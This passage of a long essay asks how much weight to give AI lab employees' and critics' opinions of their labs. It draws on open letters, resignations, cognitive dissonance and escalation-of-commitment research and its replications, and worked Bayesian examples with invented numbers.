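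The Decoder points out that the signatories also wanted different things. In their published comments, an OpenAI researcher said the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, but one of his colleagues wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors carried on. An Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they didn't want a pause.

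Some of the comments are more informative than the signatures. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Many other signatories blamed competition between labs or countries, which an employee can do without criticizing her own lab. Someone unwilling to contradict an employer would be much more likely to sign the letter than to write what Scholz did.

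Almost a quarter of the first signatories, 267 people, stayed anonymous, so some staff evidently saw a risk even in signing a letter that their bosses had signed. They may have feared strangers online or the government rather than their managers. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI had signed a different letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to drop limits on military uses of its models. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had turned down. Engadget reported that about half of the more than 450 signatories withheld their names. We would expect this higher share if people hide their names more often when they disagree with their employer, but almost 400 of the signatories worked at Google, so the difference could also reflect that company's culture or the letter's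 subject.

In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed an open letter saying that their companies' broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Signing that letter is better evidence of independence, at least for those who still worked at the companies.

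"Pacing the Frontier" also pleased much of the safety community. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years and thought its organisers had said about as much as they could without losing signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought it was still "softpedaling". He complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, while the signatories could take it to mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought that was the right choice. An employee could therefore sign without falling out with her managers or with most of her friends outside the lab.

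### What outsiders have at stake

Members of the safety community also have a personal stake in what they believe about the labs, partly because some of them encouraged people to work there. This came up in November 2025, when Mikhail Samin published a long post arguing that Anthropic's leaders were untrustworthy. He accused them of breaking assurances that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and of quietly weakening safety commitments while lobbying against regulation. He also thought the trust set up to oversee the company might be too weak to restrain it.

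One commenter thought many of the hostile replies to the post came from people who could not face having been wrong. The community had supported OpenAI at first, and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had encouraged people to work there. The commenter said the same thing then happened with Anthropic, wrote "So, we were fooled twice", and called this embarrassing.

Embarrassment could make someone defend Anthropic, especially if she had persuaded friends to join it. It could also make her condemn the company more harshly than the evidence warrants, to show that nobody will fool her a third time. The commenter, who described Anthropic as "shamelessly evil", did not mention that possibility. Another participant disputed the commenter's claim that almost anyone would abandon their principles for billions of dollars. If the leaders of AI companies are unusually willing to do so, the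 community could have withheld its support from them, but only if it had been better at recognising such people.

Some objections to Samin's post also had nothing to do with pride. One critic said that "untrustworthy" meant little unless Samin compared Anthropic with other labs or with companies in general. This critic disclosed that about two-thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares and that they were friends with people Samin had criticised before. The shares, if anything, gave them a reason to welcome an attack on OpenAI's rival, while the friendships gave them a reason to be hard on Samin. The disclosure was honest, but readers can't tell from it which interest had more influence, and the objection is fair either way.

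Samin has a reputation at stake too. People congratulated him on the post, which he said made him sad because he disliked having to write it. He may well mean that, but a person known for calling Anthropic untrustworthy will still look foolish if the company keeps its promises. He did remove a quotation and apologise after learning that the words he had attributed to an Anthropic employee were another person's recollection of what the employee had said. He lost only one piece of evidence among many by doing so, far less than he would have lost by withdrawing the main accusation.

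An experienced blogger suggested that Samin call the post "Anthropic: A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing". Samin thought that title would fit the contents better, but he chose a milder one so that Anthropic's staff would be more likely to consider the argument. Like Ruth when she wrote for the forum, he kept his opinion but changed what he said to suit an audience whose views he knew.

An Anthropic employee on the alignment team replied that they were very tired of these discussions, but still thought working at the company, even outside safety roles, was a great way to make AI safer. They accepted some of Samin's facts but not his interpretation, and said they had private information that supported the opposite conclusion. Another reader answered that, without sharing the information, the employee was in effect asking everyone to defer to their judgement. That was true, but the employee may not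 have been allowed to share it. Their view was unwelcome on the forum, though their colleagues could read the reply too.

An OpenAI employee was also glad that Anthropic existed, because competition would stop any one company from controlling AI. The same employee thought many criticisms of both companies were naive, so the defence of Anthropic was partly a defence of OpenAI, even though praise for a rival looks disinterested.

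Someone who had once worked at MIRI thought that many of Anthropic's staff trusted its leaders too much, but also that it was probably good that the company had pushed the frontier. Anthropic's supporters and its critics would each have disliked part of this position, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to win approval from either side.

Another participant suspected that the real disagreement was about how likely AI is to destroy humanity. A reader who had changed their mind about Anthropic agreed. They argued that if the danger is great, nothing the company does well can make up for its part in making AI more capable, and they had once thought this themselves. They now thought the danger was lower and that Anthropic had done a lot of good, and they were "grudgingly impressed" that its leaders had been right when they themselves had been wrong. Ruth's friend should therefore ask both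 employees and critics how likely they think a catastrophe is before he attributes their opinions to a desire to impress certain people. Their answers will partly reflect social influence too, since people also learn from their friends how worried to be.

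## The cost of admitting that a past choice was wrong

The reader who was grudgingly impressed by Anthropic had to give up only an opinion, but if Ruth decides that her lab does harm, she also has to decide what to think of the years she spent helping it.

She would probably feel guilty. Zarkesh found it unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and some people have felt this about a whole career. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models, left Google in 2023 after about a decade and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

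Ruth would also lose some confidence in her own judgement. She looked into the lab before she joined, and has since decided several times to stay when she could have left. If she was wrong every time, she may wonder what else she is wrong about. This could trouble her even if the lab did little harm and her own work had no part in it.

The guilt and self-doubt that would come with admitting a past choice was wrong give an employee a reason not to change her mind at all. To save face, she would only have to keep quiet about changing her mind, although it's easier to defend a lab in public if she still believes in it.

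Admitting that a past choice was wrong may well get harder with time. The longer Ruth stays, the more releases she has worked on and the more often she has decided not to leave. Promotion also makes her responsible for more. A junior tester can tell herself that she only ran the tests, but the head of testing can't, because she decided which results the chief executive would see. If Ruth persuaded four friends to join, she may also feel responsible for what they built there and for the other jobs they gave up. She would then have to doubt both her own choice and the advice she gave them, which they still remember.

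On the other hand, someone with a long career has other achievements to fall back on and may find it easier to get another job. Ruth could also conclude that the lab used to do good and has changed. That would mean she was right to join and gave her friends good advice at the time. This explanation gets more plausible the longer she has been there, because companies change, but she would still have to explain why she stayed after the lab changed.

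### A dollar for a lie

The best-known theory of why people defend what they have done is cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, such as "this lab does harm" and "I have worked here for five years", and they try to relieve the discomfort. An employee can't undo the five years, so it may be easier to change their opinion of the lab.

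Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, suggested that the amount of dissonance depends on this fraction:

D / (D + C)

In the fraction D/(D + C), D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with what the person did, and C is the total weight of the thoughts that justify it, such as the thought of being well paid. If D is 3, a small payment with a weight of 1 makes the fraction 0.75, and a large payment with a weight of 9 makes it 0.25. These weights are invented, but they show why the theory makes the surprising prediction that people who act against their beliefs for a small reward should change their beliefs more than people who do so for a large one.

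To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had Stanford students spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off, then another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then claimed that his usual assistant was away and offered some of the students either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for the researchers, that the tasks were fun. Afterwards, in what they thought was an unrelated survey by the psychology department, the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who had not told the lie averaged −0.45, those paid twenty dollars averaged −0.05, and those paid one dollar averaged +1.35.

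If the theory applies to labs, high pay should somewhat protect employees' judgement. An engineer who can say "I did it for the money" can justify her years at the lab without believing that the lab is good. But this reason doesn't much help someone who identifies strongly with the lab's mission, because she would be ashamed to give it.

Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 of their 71 students, leaving only 20 in each of the three groups. Some of the 11 had become suspicious, but four of the seven dropped from the one-dollar group had refused the job, told the woman the truth, or demanded her phone number so that they could explain. Such people seem less likely than most to persuade themselves that turning pegs is fun, so leaving them out may have raised the group's average enjoyment rating.

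### The replication in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied freedom of choice instead of payment. They asked students to write in favour of something they opposed and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. Students who were reminded can't tell themselves they had no choice, so they should feel more dissonance and change their opinion more.

In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries to test this. In most laboratories, some students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees and believed that a university committee would read them. A comparison group suggested other topics for the committee to look into.

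| What the students wrote | How free they felt to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the unpopular policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Discomfort while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.13 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.16 |
| Suggestions on other topics, after a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.87 |

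The reminder that they could refuse made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their opinions. The researchers had based their design on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, with ten students in each group. Writing the arguments did change students' opinions by about half a point, or 0.26 standard deviations, whether or not they felt free to refuse, but they still strongly opposed the policy.

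Two defenders of dissonance theory, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, objected that the students who wrote on instruction still felt moderately free. If so, both groups may have felt dissonance, and comparing them would show nothing. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that in nine earlier studies, participants who were supposed to feel unfree had felt even freer than these students, yet the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. *When Replication Fails*, the paper containing this reply, accepts that failing to replicate one kind of experiment doesn't disprove the theory. But it also reviews 104 earlier studies of this kind and finds that they averaged about 17 people per condition, when detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology takes about 86 per condition. None of the 104 studies was preregistered.

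The half-point difference might be due to dissonance, since the students who argued for the policy did feel more uncomfortable. They may also have persuaded themselves by spending a few minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees and finding some of them convincing. Vaidis and colleagues found that the students who felt most uncomfortable supported the policy least, which is some evidence against the idea that discomfort pushes people to change their minds. But the students reported their discomfort at the end, and those who had come to support the policy may have remembered feeling less of it.

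The replication did not vary payment, so it did not directly test Festinger and Carlsmith's own result. It does weaken the claim that people change their beliefs because they chose freely and have to live with the choice, which is the part of the theory that fits Ruth best. If the self-persuasion explanation is right, Ruth may come to think slightly better of her lab after writing its recruitment page, even if her manager made her do it. Self-persuasion could also affect a critic who writes one article after another against the labs. The students wrote for at most five minutes and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so we can't tell what a hundred recruitment calls over several years would do.

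### Putting more into a bad choice

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Research on it is mostly about money, whereas cognitive dissonance is about beliefs. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, while others read that another executive had chosen. They all then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million between the divisions. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The average was between $8 million and $10 million if the division had done well or somebody else had picked it.

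Staw thought the students were trying to justify their first decision. But they had presumably picked the division they thought had better prospects, and may have still thought so after a few bad years. The students who inherited somebody else's choice might have disagreed with it from the start. This difference in prior beliefs could look like a need for self-justification, as it could with Lucy, who joined her lab because she already thought well of it.

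Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. People gave more money to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had picked it. However, the researchers did not ask those who made the first decision to justify it in writing, as Staw had, because they worried that this would improve participants' memory of the information. If writing down reasons is persuasive in itself, as it may have been in the tuition experiment, Staw's written step could have produced some of the original effect.

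Other replications have had more success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports a preregistered study that partly supported Staw's findings. There is also some experimental evidence that people who made the first decision look for the same information as everyone else but interpret it more favourably. This is much closer to what might happen to Ruth than the investment decisions are.

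People may persist for reasons other than self-justification. Olivola (2018) lists several explanations researchers have suggested for the related habit of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it, including a dislike of waste and a wish to avoid regret. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 35 years of research to compare theories of escalation. The studies it used predate the replications, and pooling can't correct for unsuccessful experiments that nobody published.

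Concern for other people may also make it hard to admit that a past choice was wrong. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes two experiments in which people were more likely to persist with a task after putting effort into it, even when giving up would waste nothing. In the second, they also persisted more when a partner had made the effort, even though they then had no decision of their own to justify. They persisted more, too, when they believed the partner could see what they decided. Ruth may likewise find it hard to give up on the lab because of what her four friends have put into it, and harder still if they would know she had given up.

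### Supervisors and bankers

Field studies come closer to the judgements that matter at an AI lab because the people in them were doing their real jobs. In 1988 David Schoorman published a study of performance ratings for 354 clerical workers at a large public organisation. Supervisors who had taken part in the decision to hire or promote a worker, and had agreed with it, gave higher ratings than supervisors who had played no part. Those who had taken part but disagreed gave lower ratings.

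Schoorman concluded that the supervisors were sticking to their earlier judgements, but those judgements may also have been right. A supervisor is likely to pick someone she works well with, and if she opposed a candidate, she may have noticed a real weakness. She may also give the person she wanted more help and better work, so that this person actually performs better than the one she opposed. In that case her ratings would be accurate, although she would be partly responsible for the difference.

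The behavior of the supervisors who rated people low is also relevant to the labs' critics. Someone who warned in 2021 that Anthropic would end up racing like its competitors has a prediction to defend, and may read each new policy as a sign that it has come true. But some of these critics will have judged the labs more accurately from the start.

In a 1997 study, Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years to see when they recognised that loans had gone bad. A bank can do this by setting aside money for expected losses and eventually by writing a loan off. Banks did more of both after senior executives had left. We would expect this if executives find it hard to admit that loans made under their management were mistakes, and their successors find it easier.

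But new executives have good reasons to recognise losses quickly even if their predecessors were objective. They can blame those predecessors for the losses, and profits will look better in later years if the losses are already in the accounts. A board that has lost patience with a bank's loans might also replace the executives and demand write-offs at about the same time. Following the banks over several years helps to establish whether the change of executives or the write-offs came first, but it can't rule out a common cause.

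The study also can't show what the executives who left had believed. They may have been sincerely optimistic about the loans, or they may have known the loans were bad and kept this out of the accounts. The outcome was the same for depositors, but the difference matters a great deal for interpreting Ruth's opinion of her lab. Either way, a lab that wants an honest review of an old safety decision has some reason to ask people who did not make it, and perhaps to rotate staff so that such people are available.

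### When scientists admit mistakes

People may stay committed to a mistake partly because they overestimate the harm of admitting it. In 2015, Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists to consider a finding that other researchers had tried and failed to repeat. Scientists who imagined that the finding was their own expected more damage to their reputation than other scientists expected for a colleague in the same position. The scientists also thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't.

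So at least in this imagined case, scientists overestimated how badly a failed replication would hurt them, and admitting the mistake helped. Ruth may be overestimating the loss of face too. But scientists have a tradition of praising people who correct themselves, and those in the study had no stake in other people's findings. If Ruth tells her colleagues that she was wrong to join the lab, she implies that they were wrong too. They may take it much worse than a scientist takes a stranger's correction. Her friends outside the lab might welcome it, especially those who told her not to join.

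The study also concerned only reputation. A psychologist whose experiment fails to replicate has usually wasted some time and journal space, but an engineer who decides that she has made a catastrophe more likely would face something worse, including guilt that might remain even if her friends forgave her completely.

The Loss-of-Confidence Project, published by Julia Rohrer and colleagues in 2021, collected statements from thirteen psychologists explaining why they no longer trusted one of their own published findings. In an accompanying survey of about 300 researchers, 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and few had made this public.

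Researchers who had never doubted their work may have been less interested in answering the survey, so the true share could well be lower. Still, the results suggest that many people can admit a professional mistake to themselves but seem to find it harder to tell others. If lab employees are like these researchers, they may have more doubts in private than they express in public. However, a scientist can lose confidence in one paper and still be proud of her career, whereas few lab employees can treat their decision to work at a lab as such a small part of theirs.

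### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon and Zoë Hitzig left frontier labs in 2026 and publicly explained why. Hitzig, an economist, resigned from OpenAI in February after two years, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that she had deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy, though she didn't consider advertising immoral. She said that week's events had confirmed her "slow realization" that the company seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

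Coxon left Anthropic in September after four months, before any of his equity there had vested. He told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later under pressure to race, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

Coxon left quickly and Hitzig stayed for two years, but that is not enough to conclude that he had little to defend or that she was reluctant to admit what she was seeing. The word "slow" could describe such reluctance, but it could also describe someone who changed her mind at the right speed, because a company that gradually stops asking certain questions gives its staff evidence of this only gradually. She also left over a particular event, OpenAI's testing of advertisements, which had not begun when she had been there for four months.

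Coxon's tenure is also longer if we count his time at both labs. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of behaving irresponsibly, so he had three years of work to reconsider, longer than Hitzig had spent at OpenAI. He had also chosen to join Anthropic after seeing OpenAI from the inside. If past choices make people slow to speak out, that choice should have held him back as much as a long stay at Anthropic would have.

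Neither Hitzig nor Coxon had to say that joining was a mistake. Hitzig's account is compatible with OpenAI having been a good place to work when she arrived, and Coxon was mainly concerned about the future. These explanations may be accurate, but they are also the least painful kind to give for a resignation, so the two cases tell us little about how people manage when they can't explain leaving that way.

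Like Zarkesh, Coxon now also has a resignation to defend. He gave up his Anthropic equity, so on Festinger's theory he has few outside reasons to justify resigning and more need to believe he was right. Writing his resignation post may also have made him a little more convinced, as writing about tuition fees did for the students.

Many people with long careers behind them have given similar warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four occasions since 2023 when someone more senior than Coxon did so. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Hinton was 75 when he left Google and had no further career to protect, so admitting regret may have been easier for him than for someone of 40. These cases show that people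 can leave after a long tenure, but not whether long tenure makes leaving harder, because nobody has counted the senior people who had the same doubts and stayed.

Even a long list of resignations would be hard to interpret. Anthropic has grown so fast that most people who leave will be recent hires, even if tenure has no effect on whether someone leaves.

In a survey of current staff at a single moment, the departure of doubters could look like a change of mind among those who stayed. Suppose a lab hires 100 people, of whom 60 think it does good and 40 have doubts. Each year 10 per cent of the supporters and 30 per cent of the doubters leave, and nobody ever changes their mind. After four years about 39 supporters and 10 doubters remain, so 80 per cent think the lab does good, up from 60 per cent of the original group. Someone who compared them with new recruits might conclude that years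 at the lab had made people less critical.

To avoid this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, perhaps by asking new employees in confidence what they think of the lab in their first week, repeating the questions every year, and continuing after people leave. They would also need to record promotions, equity and how many friends each person had recruited. If individual employees became more favourable as they stayed, selection could not explain the change, but they might have learned things that justified it.

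Researchers could compare employees who joined a lab at almost the same time but differ in their responsibility for a past decision. Suppose a lab makes a controversial release in June. Engineers who joined the release team in April share some responsibility for it, while those who joined in August do not, although the two groups have similar experience and equity. A year later, researchers could show both groups the same new evidence about the release and ask how serious it looks. If the April group found it less serious, they might be defending their part in the release. They might also remember a precaution missing from the evidence, so the researchers should ask them what they know that the August group doesn't, and then check whether it is true.

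## Whether these stakes are a reason to discount what employees say

Ruth's friend has heard her opinion of the lab and has to decide how much of it to believe. He knows that she has friends there and has put in years of work, but he can't run experiments on her or follow her career for a decade. If he gives her opinion less weight because of these stakes, he is discounting it.

In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend* (May 2026), the blogger Brangus advised people who worry about AI but don't know the field well to take Anthropic employees' beliefs about how alignment is going with "an appropriately large grain of salt". Brangus wrote that the staff own stock worth millions and, perhaps worse, have made many close friends at the company. Brangus also had the impression that colleagues frown on anyone who is openly very critical of it. Brangus thought some of the staff are brilliant and highly principled,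 but would find it very hard to believe that they and all their friends were mostly making the world worse, even if it were true.

The argument behind this advice goes as follows:

1. An employee has a strong stake in thinking well of her lab.
2. Stakes like hers make people more likely to think well of their lab, whether or not it does good.
3. Her good opinion is therefore weaker evidence that the lab does good than it would be if she had no stake.

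Brangus makes a good case that the stakes are large. Showing that they change what people believe is harder, because the experiments on group identity found a fairly small effect in a different setting, and the research on loyalty mostly measured what people say and do. But Ruth's friend doesn't need to know whether she has fooled herself or is keeping her doubts to herself, because either way he will hear praise more often than the lab deserves it.

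In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne asks when it is reasonable to discount someone's word because of bias. He borrows an example in which you attend a contest for high-school musicians and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight, because parents tend to misjudge their own children's playing. Ballantyne adds that this holds only if you don't know of anything that would counteract the bias. If Aksel's father judges such contests for a living and has training in avoiding favouritism, you can no longer assume that he is biased.

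Listing biases in public, as Drake Thomas did, does not show that an employee can counteract them. It would be better evidence if the employee had once delayed a release that friends had worked on. Ruth also differs from Aksel's father because she has seen test results that her friend hasn't, whereas he heard the same performance as everyone else in the hall.

### What praise and criticism are worth

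The numbers here are invented. Ruth's friend thinks a certain lab is equally likely to do good or not, and he asks a randomly chosen employee there for an opinion. If employees had no stakes, 90 per cent of them would praise a lab that does good and 40 per cent would praise one that doesn't. Suppose stakes win over or silence half of the critics at either kind of lab, so that praise rises to 95 per cent and 70 per cent.

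| What he hears | How often, if the lab does good | How often, if it doesn't | Probability that the lab does good, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise, without stakes | 90% | 40% | 69% |
| Praise, with stakes | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Criticism, without stakes | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Criticism, with stakes | 5% | 30% | 14% |

Stakes make praise less informative because they add more of it at labs that don't deserve it than at labs that do good, where nearly everyone would have praised the lab anyway. Praise should still make Ruth's friend slightly more confident in the lab, so a discount is not a reason to ignore employees or believe the opposite of what they say. Praise from a stranger with no stake might be even less informative. If he knew so little about labs that he praised good ones 55 per cent of the time and others 50 per cent of the time, his praise would raise the probability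 that the lab does good to only 52 per cent.

Criticism from an employee is much stronger evidence than praise. In the table, the stake makes her criticism rarer but leaves it exactly as strong as evidence, so the common explanation that she is speaking against her own interest doesn't account for the difference. The stake makes criticism more credible if it silences a larger share of mistaken critics than of correct ones, which could happen if people with vague doubts keep quiet and people with strong evidence speak up. It makes criticism less credible if the labs that do harm are also the ones that frighten their staff most.

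The calculation also depends on the employee having been picked at random. If a lab does good and 5 per cent of its 5,300 staff are critical of it, there are 265 critics, so a journalist looking for one would find one. The company's press office could find someone to praise it even more easily. Ballantyne compares this with a trial, where a wise juror knows that each lawyer has searched for experts who support her side, and may give them less weight even if no individual expert is biased. Ruth's friend should therefore ask what share of the staff are critical and who chose the people he has heard from.

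### When the origin of a belief matters

On the argument for discounting, Ruth's stake makes her opinion weaker evidence, but it doesn't make her belief false. Philosophers disagree about whether learning where a belief came from should lower anyone's confidence in it at all.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school largely because Europe sounded more exciting. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true because of what their words mean from statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

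Some explanations of a belief give no reason to doubt it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives an example in which White believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory explains the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, if someone tells Ruth that she only thinks the release was careful because she watched the team rerun the tests, she can agree without doubting her view.

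Going to Oxford is not a reason to accept a philosophical distinction, so Cohen can't answer the same way. According to Vavova, White thinks that a discovery like Cohen's is troubling only because it draws attention to something else, such as disagreement. Cohen should worry because able people at Harvard came to the opposite conclusion, or would have if Harvard had had graduate students.

Vavova thinks the origin of a belief can itself be a problem. She imagines an experiment in which you watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and find the data convincing. You then get an email explaining that the video contained hidden cues for half of the participants, and that everyone who saw the cues read the data as the cues suggested. The experimenters won't tell you which half you were in. You should become less confident, because there is now a 50 per cent chance that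 you misread the data. You can't reassure yourself by reasoning that pet therapy works, you believe it works, and so you must have been in the half that saw no cues.

Her general rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means the reason must not rely on the belief or on the arguments for it.

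It usually makes little practical difference to Ruth whether White or Vavova is right, because many people disagree with her about her lab. It could matter if only the lab's staff had seen the tests of a new model and all of them thought the model was safe, because nobody outside would know enough to disagree. Vavova points out that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, the lack of dissent would be no comfort. On her view, the staff should worry if they had good evidence that people in their position tend to misjudge such tests. White could reach the same conclusion only by asking what equally well-informed outsiders would say.

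Some lab employees may be in a position like Cohen's. Suppose two engineers have offers from the same two labs, think the labs equally responsible, and each choose the one with the shorter commute. Four years later, each thinks her own lab is the more responsible one. At least one of them is wrong, and neither had any reason beforehand to think the other lab was a worse place to learn which was more responsible. Vavova's reasoning implies that both should lose some confidence. But Cohen had heard the same arguments as his counterparts at Harvard, whereas each engineer has seen the precautions at only one lab. Both may have reasoned well from half the evidence, and each would learn more by talking to the other than by examining her own motives.

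Other employees are more like Lucy, who thought well of her lab before she worked there, although working there may make that opinion harder to give up.

Discounting also applies only to claims that Ruth's friend has to take on her word. If she argues that careful labs attract careful researchers and so make the whole industry safer, he can look for evidence himself, and her friendships don't affect whether he finds it. But he can judge only by her reliability when she says she has seen reassuring things and can't tell him what they are.

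### If everyone has a stake

An Anthropic employee could answer Brangus that critics also have friendships and reputations at stake. If having a stake is enough reason to discount someone's views, Ruth's friend must discount everyone's and can learn from no one.

Vavova distinguishes between possible and probable error. A stake could always have misled someone, just as the experimenters in her example could have seen hidden cues themselves, but they needn't worry about this because nothing has made it likely. She rejects the stricter rule that people should lose confidence in any belief they can't independently vouch for, since that would undermine almost everything they believe. The mere fact that a critic has a stake is therefore not enough to put him on a level with Ruth, nor is her own stake enough to discount her. Each conclusion requires some reason to think that a stake of that kind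 and size often misleads people.

Ruth's friend should then discount each of them by a different amount. Someone who once wrote a post criticising Anthropic has less to lose by changing his mind than someone who has built a career on criticising it, and an engineer who joined for the technical problems has less to lose than the head of safety. Ruth's friend may find that both sides have large stakes and that he can't rely much on either. That is no objection to the argument, but he would have to rely more on things he can check without trusting anyone, such as tests that other people can repeat or promises with deadlines.

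Brangus also uses this reasoning to explain the silence of people outside the labs. Many people who work on AI safety need access to the labs' models or hope to work with the labs later. Many have told Brangus that they consciously criticise labs less to stay on good terms. If so, a researcher's failure to criticise Anthropic is weak evidence of what she thinks of it. Brangus also discloses having friends at Anthropic, which is a reason to go easy on its staff, and the essay does call them well intentioned.

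People notice stakes selectively, and the objection is right that this is a danger. Ballantyne reviews research showing that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves. In one study, American and Canadian students who disagreed with the US president's decision to invade Iraq attributed it more to self-interest than those who agreed did. Someone who thinks of stakes only when he hears an opinion he dislikes will keep his original opinions while feeling that he has been careful.

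Ballantyne also argues that Ruth's friend shouldn't conclude she is biased just because he thinks labs do harm and she, though clever and well informed, denies it. This reasoning would let him dismiss anyone who disagreed with him, including people who know far more than he does. He needs a reason to think she is biased that doesn't depend on his own opinion of labs.

### How large the discount should be

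Nobody knows how often employees praise a lab that does no good. In the example, the figure was 70 per cent. If it were 50 per cent, praise would raise the probability that the lab does good from 50 to 66 per cent, but if it were 90 per cent, only to 51 per cent. Depending on the true figure, Ruth's friend should take praise quite seriously or almost disregard it.

Vavova accepts this kind of uncertainty, comparing it to knowing that you ought to give to charity without knowing how much. That is a fair reply to the claim that an unmeasured effect can be ignored, but it doesn't justify a large discount. Brangus thinks people underestimate how strongly the incentives at Anthropic affect its staff, and gives plausible reasons but no measurement. The word "appropriately" in Brangus's advice leaves readers to decide how large the discount should be.

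Researchers could roughly estimate how often employees praise a harmful employer by studying firms now known to have done serious harm. They could collect what employees said about those firms before the harm was public and count how many praised them. The estimate might not apply to AI labs, whose staff think much more about catastrophe than most people do at work, but it would be better than a guess.

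A harder objection to discounting what employees say is that their stakes might not push them towards praise. Friends in the safety community can push them the other way, and an employee may judge the company too harshly because she is anxious not to seem like its mouthpiece. Vavova says that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them, and that the right correction could be to revise their view up, down or not at all.

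Ruth's friend is in a slightly better position than Ruth, because he only wants to know how much he can learn from her opinion, not what it would have been without the stakes. Suppose that stakes lead one employee in five to praise the lab whatever it does and one in five to criticise it whatever it does, while the rest answer as they would without stakes. Praise would then raise the probability that the lab does good to 63 per cent, compared with 69 without stakes, and criticism would lower it to 32 per cent, compared with 14. If the stakes push in both directions, he should discount praise less than he did before and start discounting criticism too.

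A social position can also improve someone's judgement. *Not So Irrelevant* connects the debate about irrelevant influences with standpoint epistemology, which holds that people's social identity can put them in a better position to get certain things right. An engineer who has sat through twenty release meetings may be quicker than any outsider to notice when a deadline is influencing how her colleagues interpret a test. Her job shaped that judgement, but her friend would be wrong to discount it for that reason. She is less likely to have such an advantage in judging whether the lab makes the world better, so he has more reason to discount what she says about that.

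### People who have left

People who have left a lab also have a stake in how they describe it, because they have a departure to justify and often a new audience that wants to hear certain things. They are not neutral witnesses, even though they no longer have to face their colleagues and some of them gave up a lot of money by leaving.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a former employee has a 15 per cent chance of criticising a lab that does good and a 30 per cent chance of criticising one that doesn't. Criticism from a former employee then lowers the probability that the lab does good from 50 to 33 per cent, whereas criticism from a current employee lowered it to 14 per cent. In this example, former and current employees are equally likely to criticise a lab that doesn't do good, but former employees are three times as likely to criticise one that does, perhaps because some of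 them left after a quarrel or a missed promotion. If Ruth's friend hears praise from her and criticism from a former colleague of hers, and the two formed their opinions separately, he should put the probability that the lab does good at about 40 per cent.

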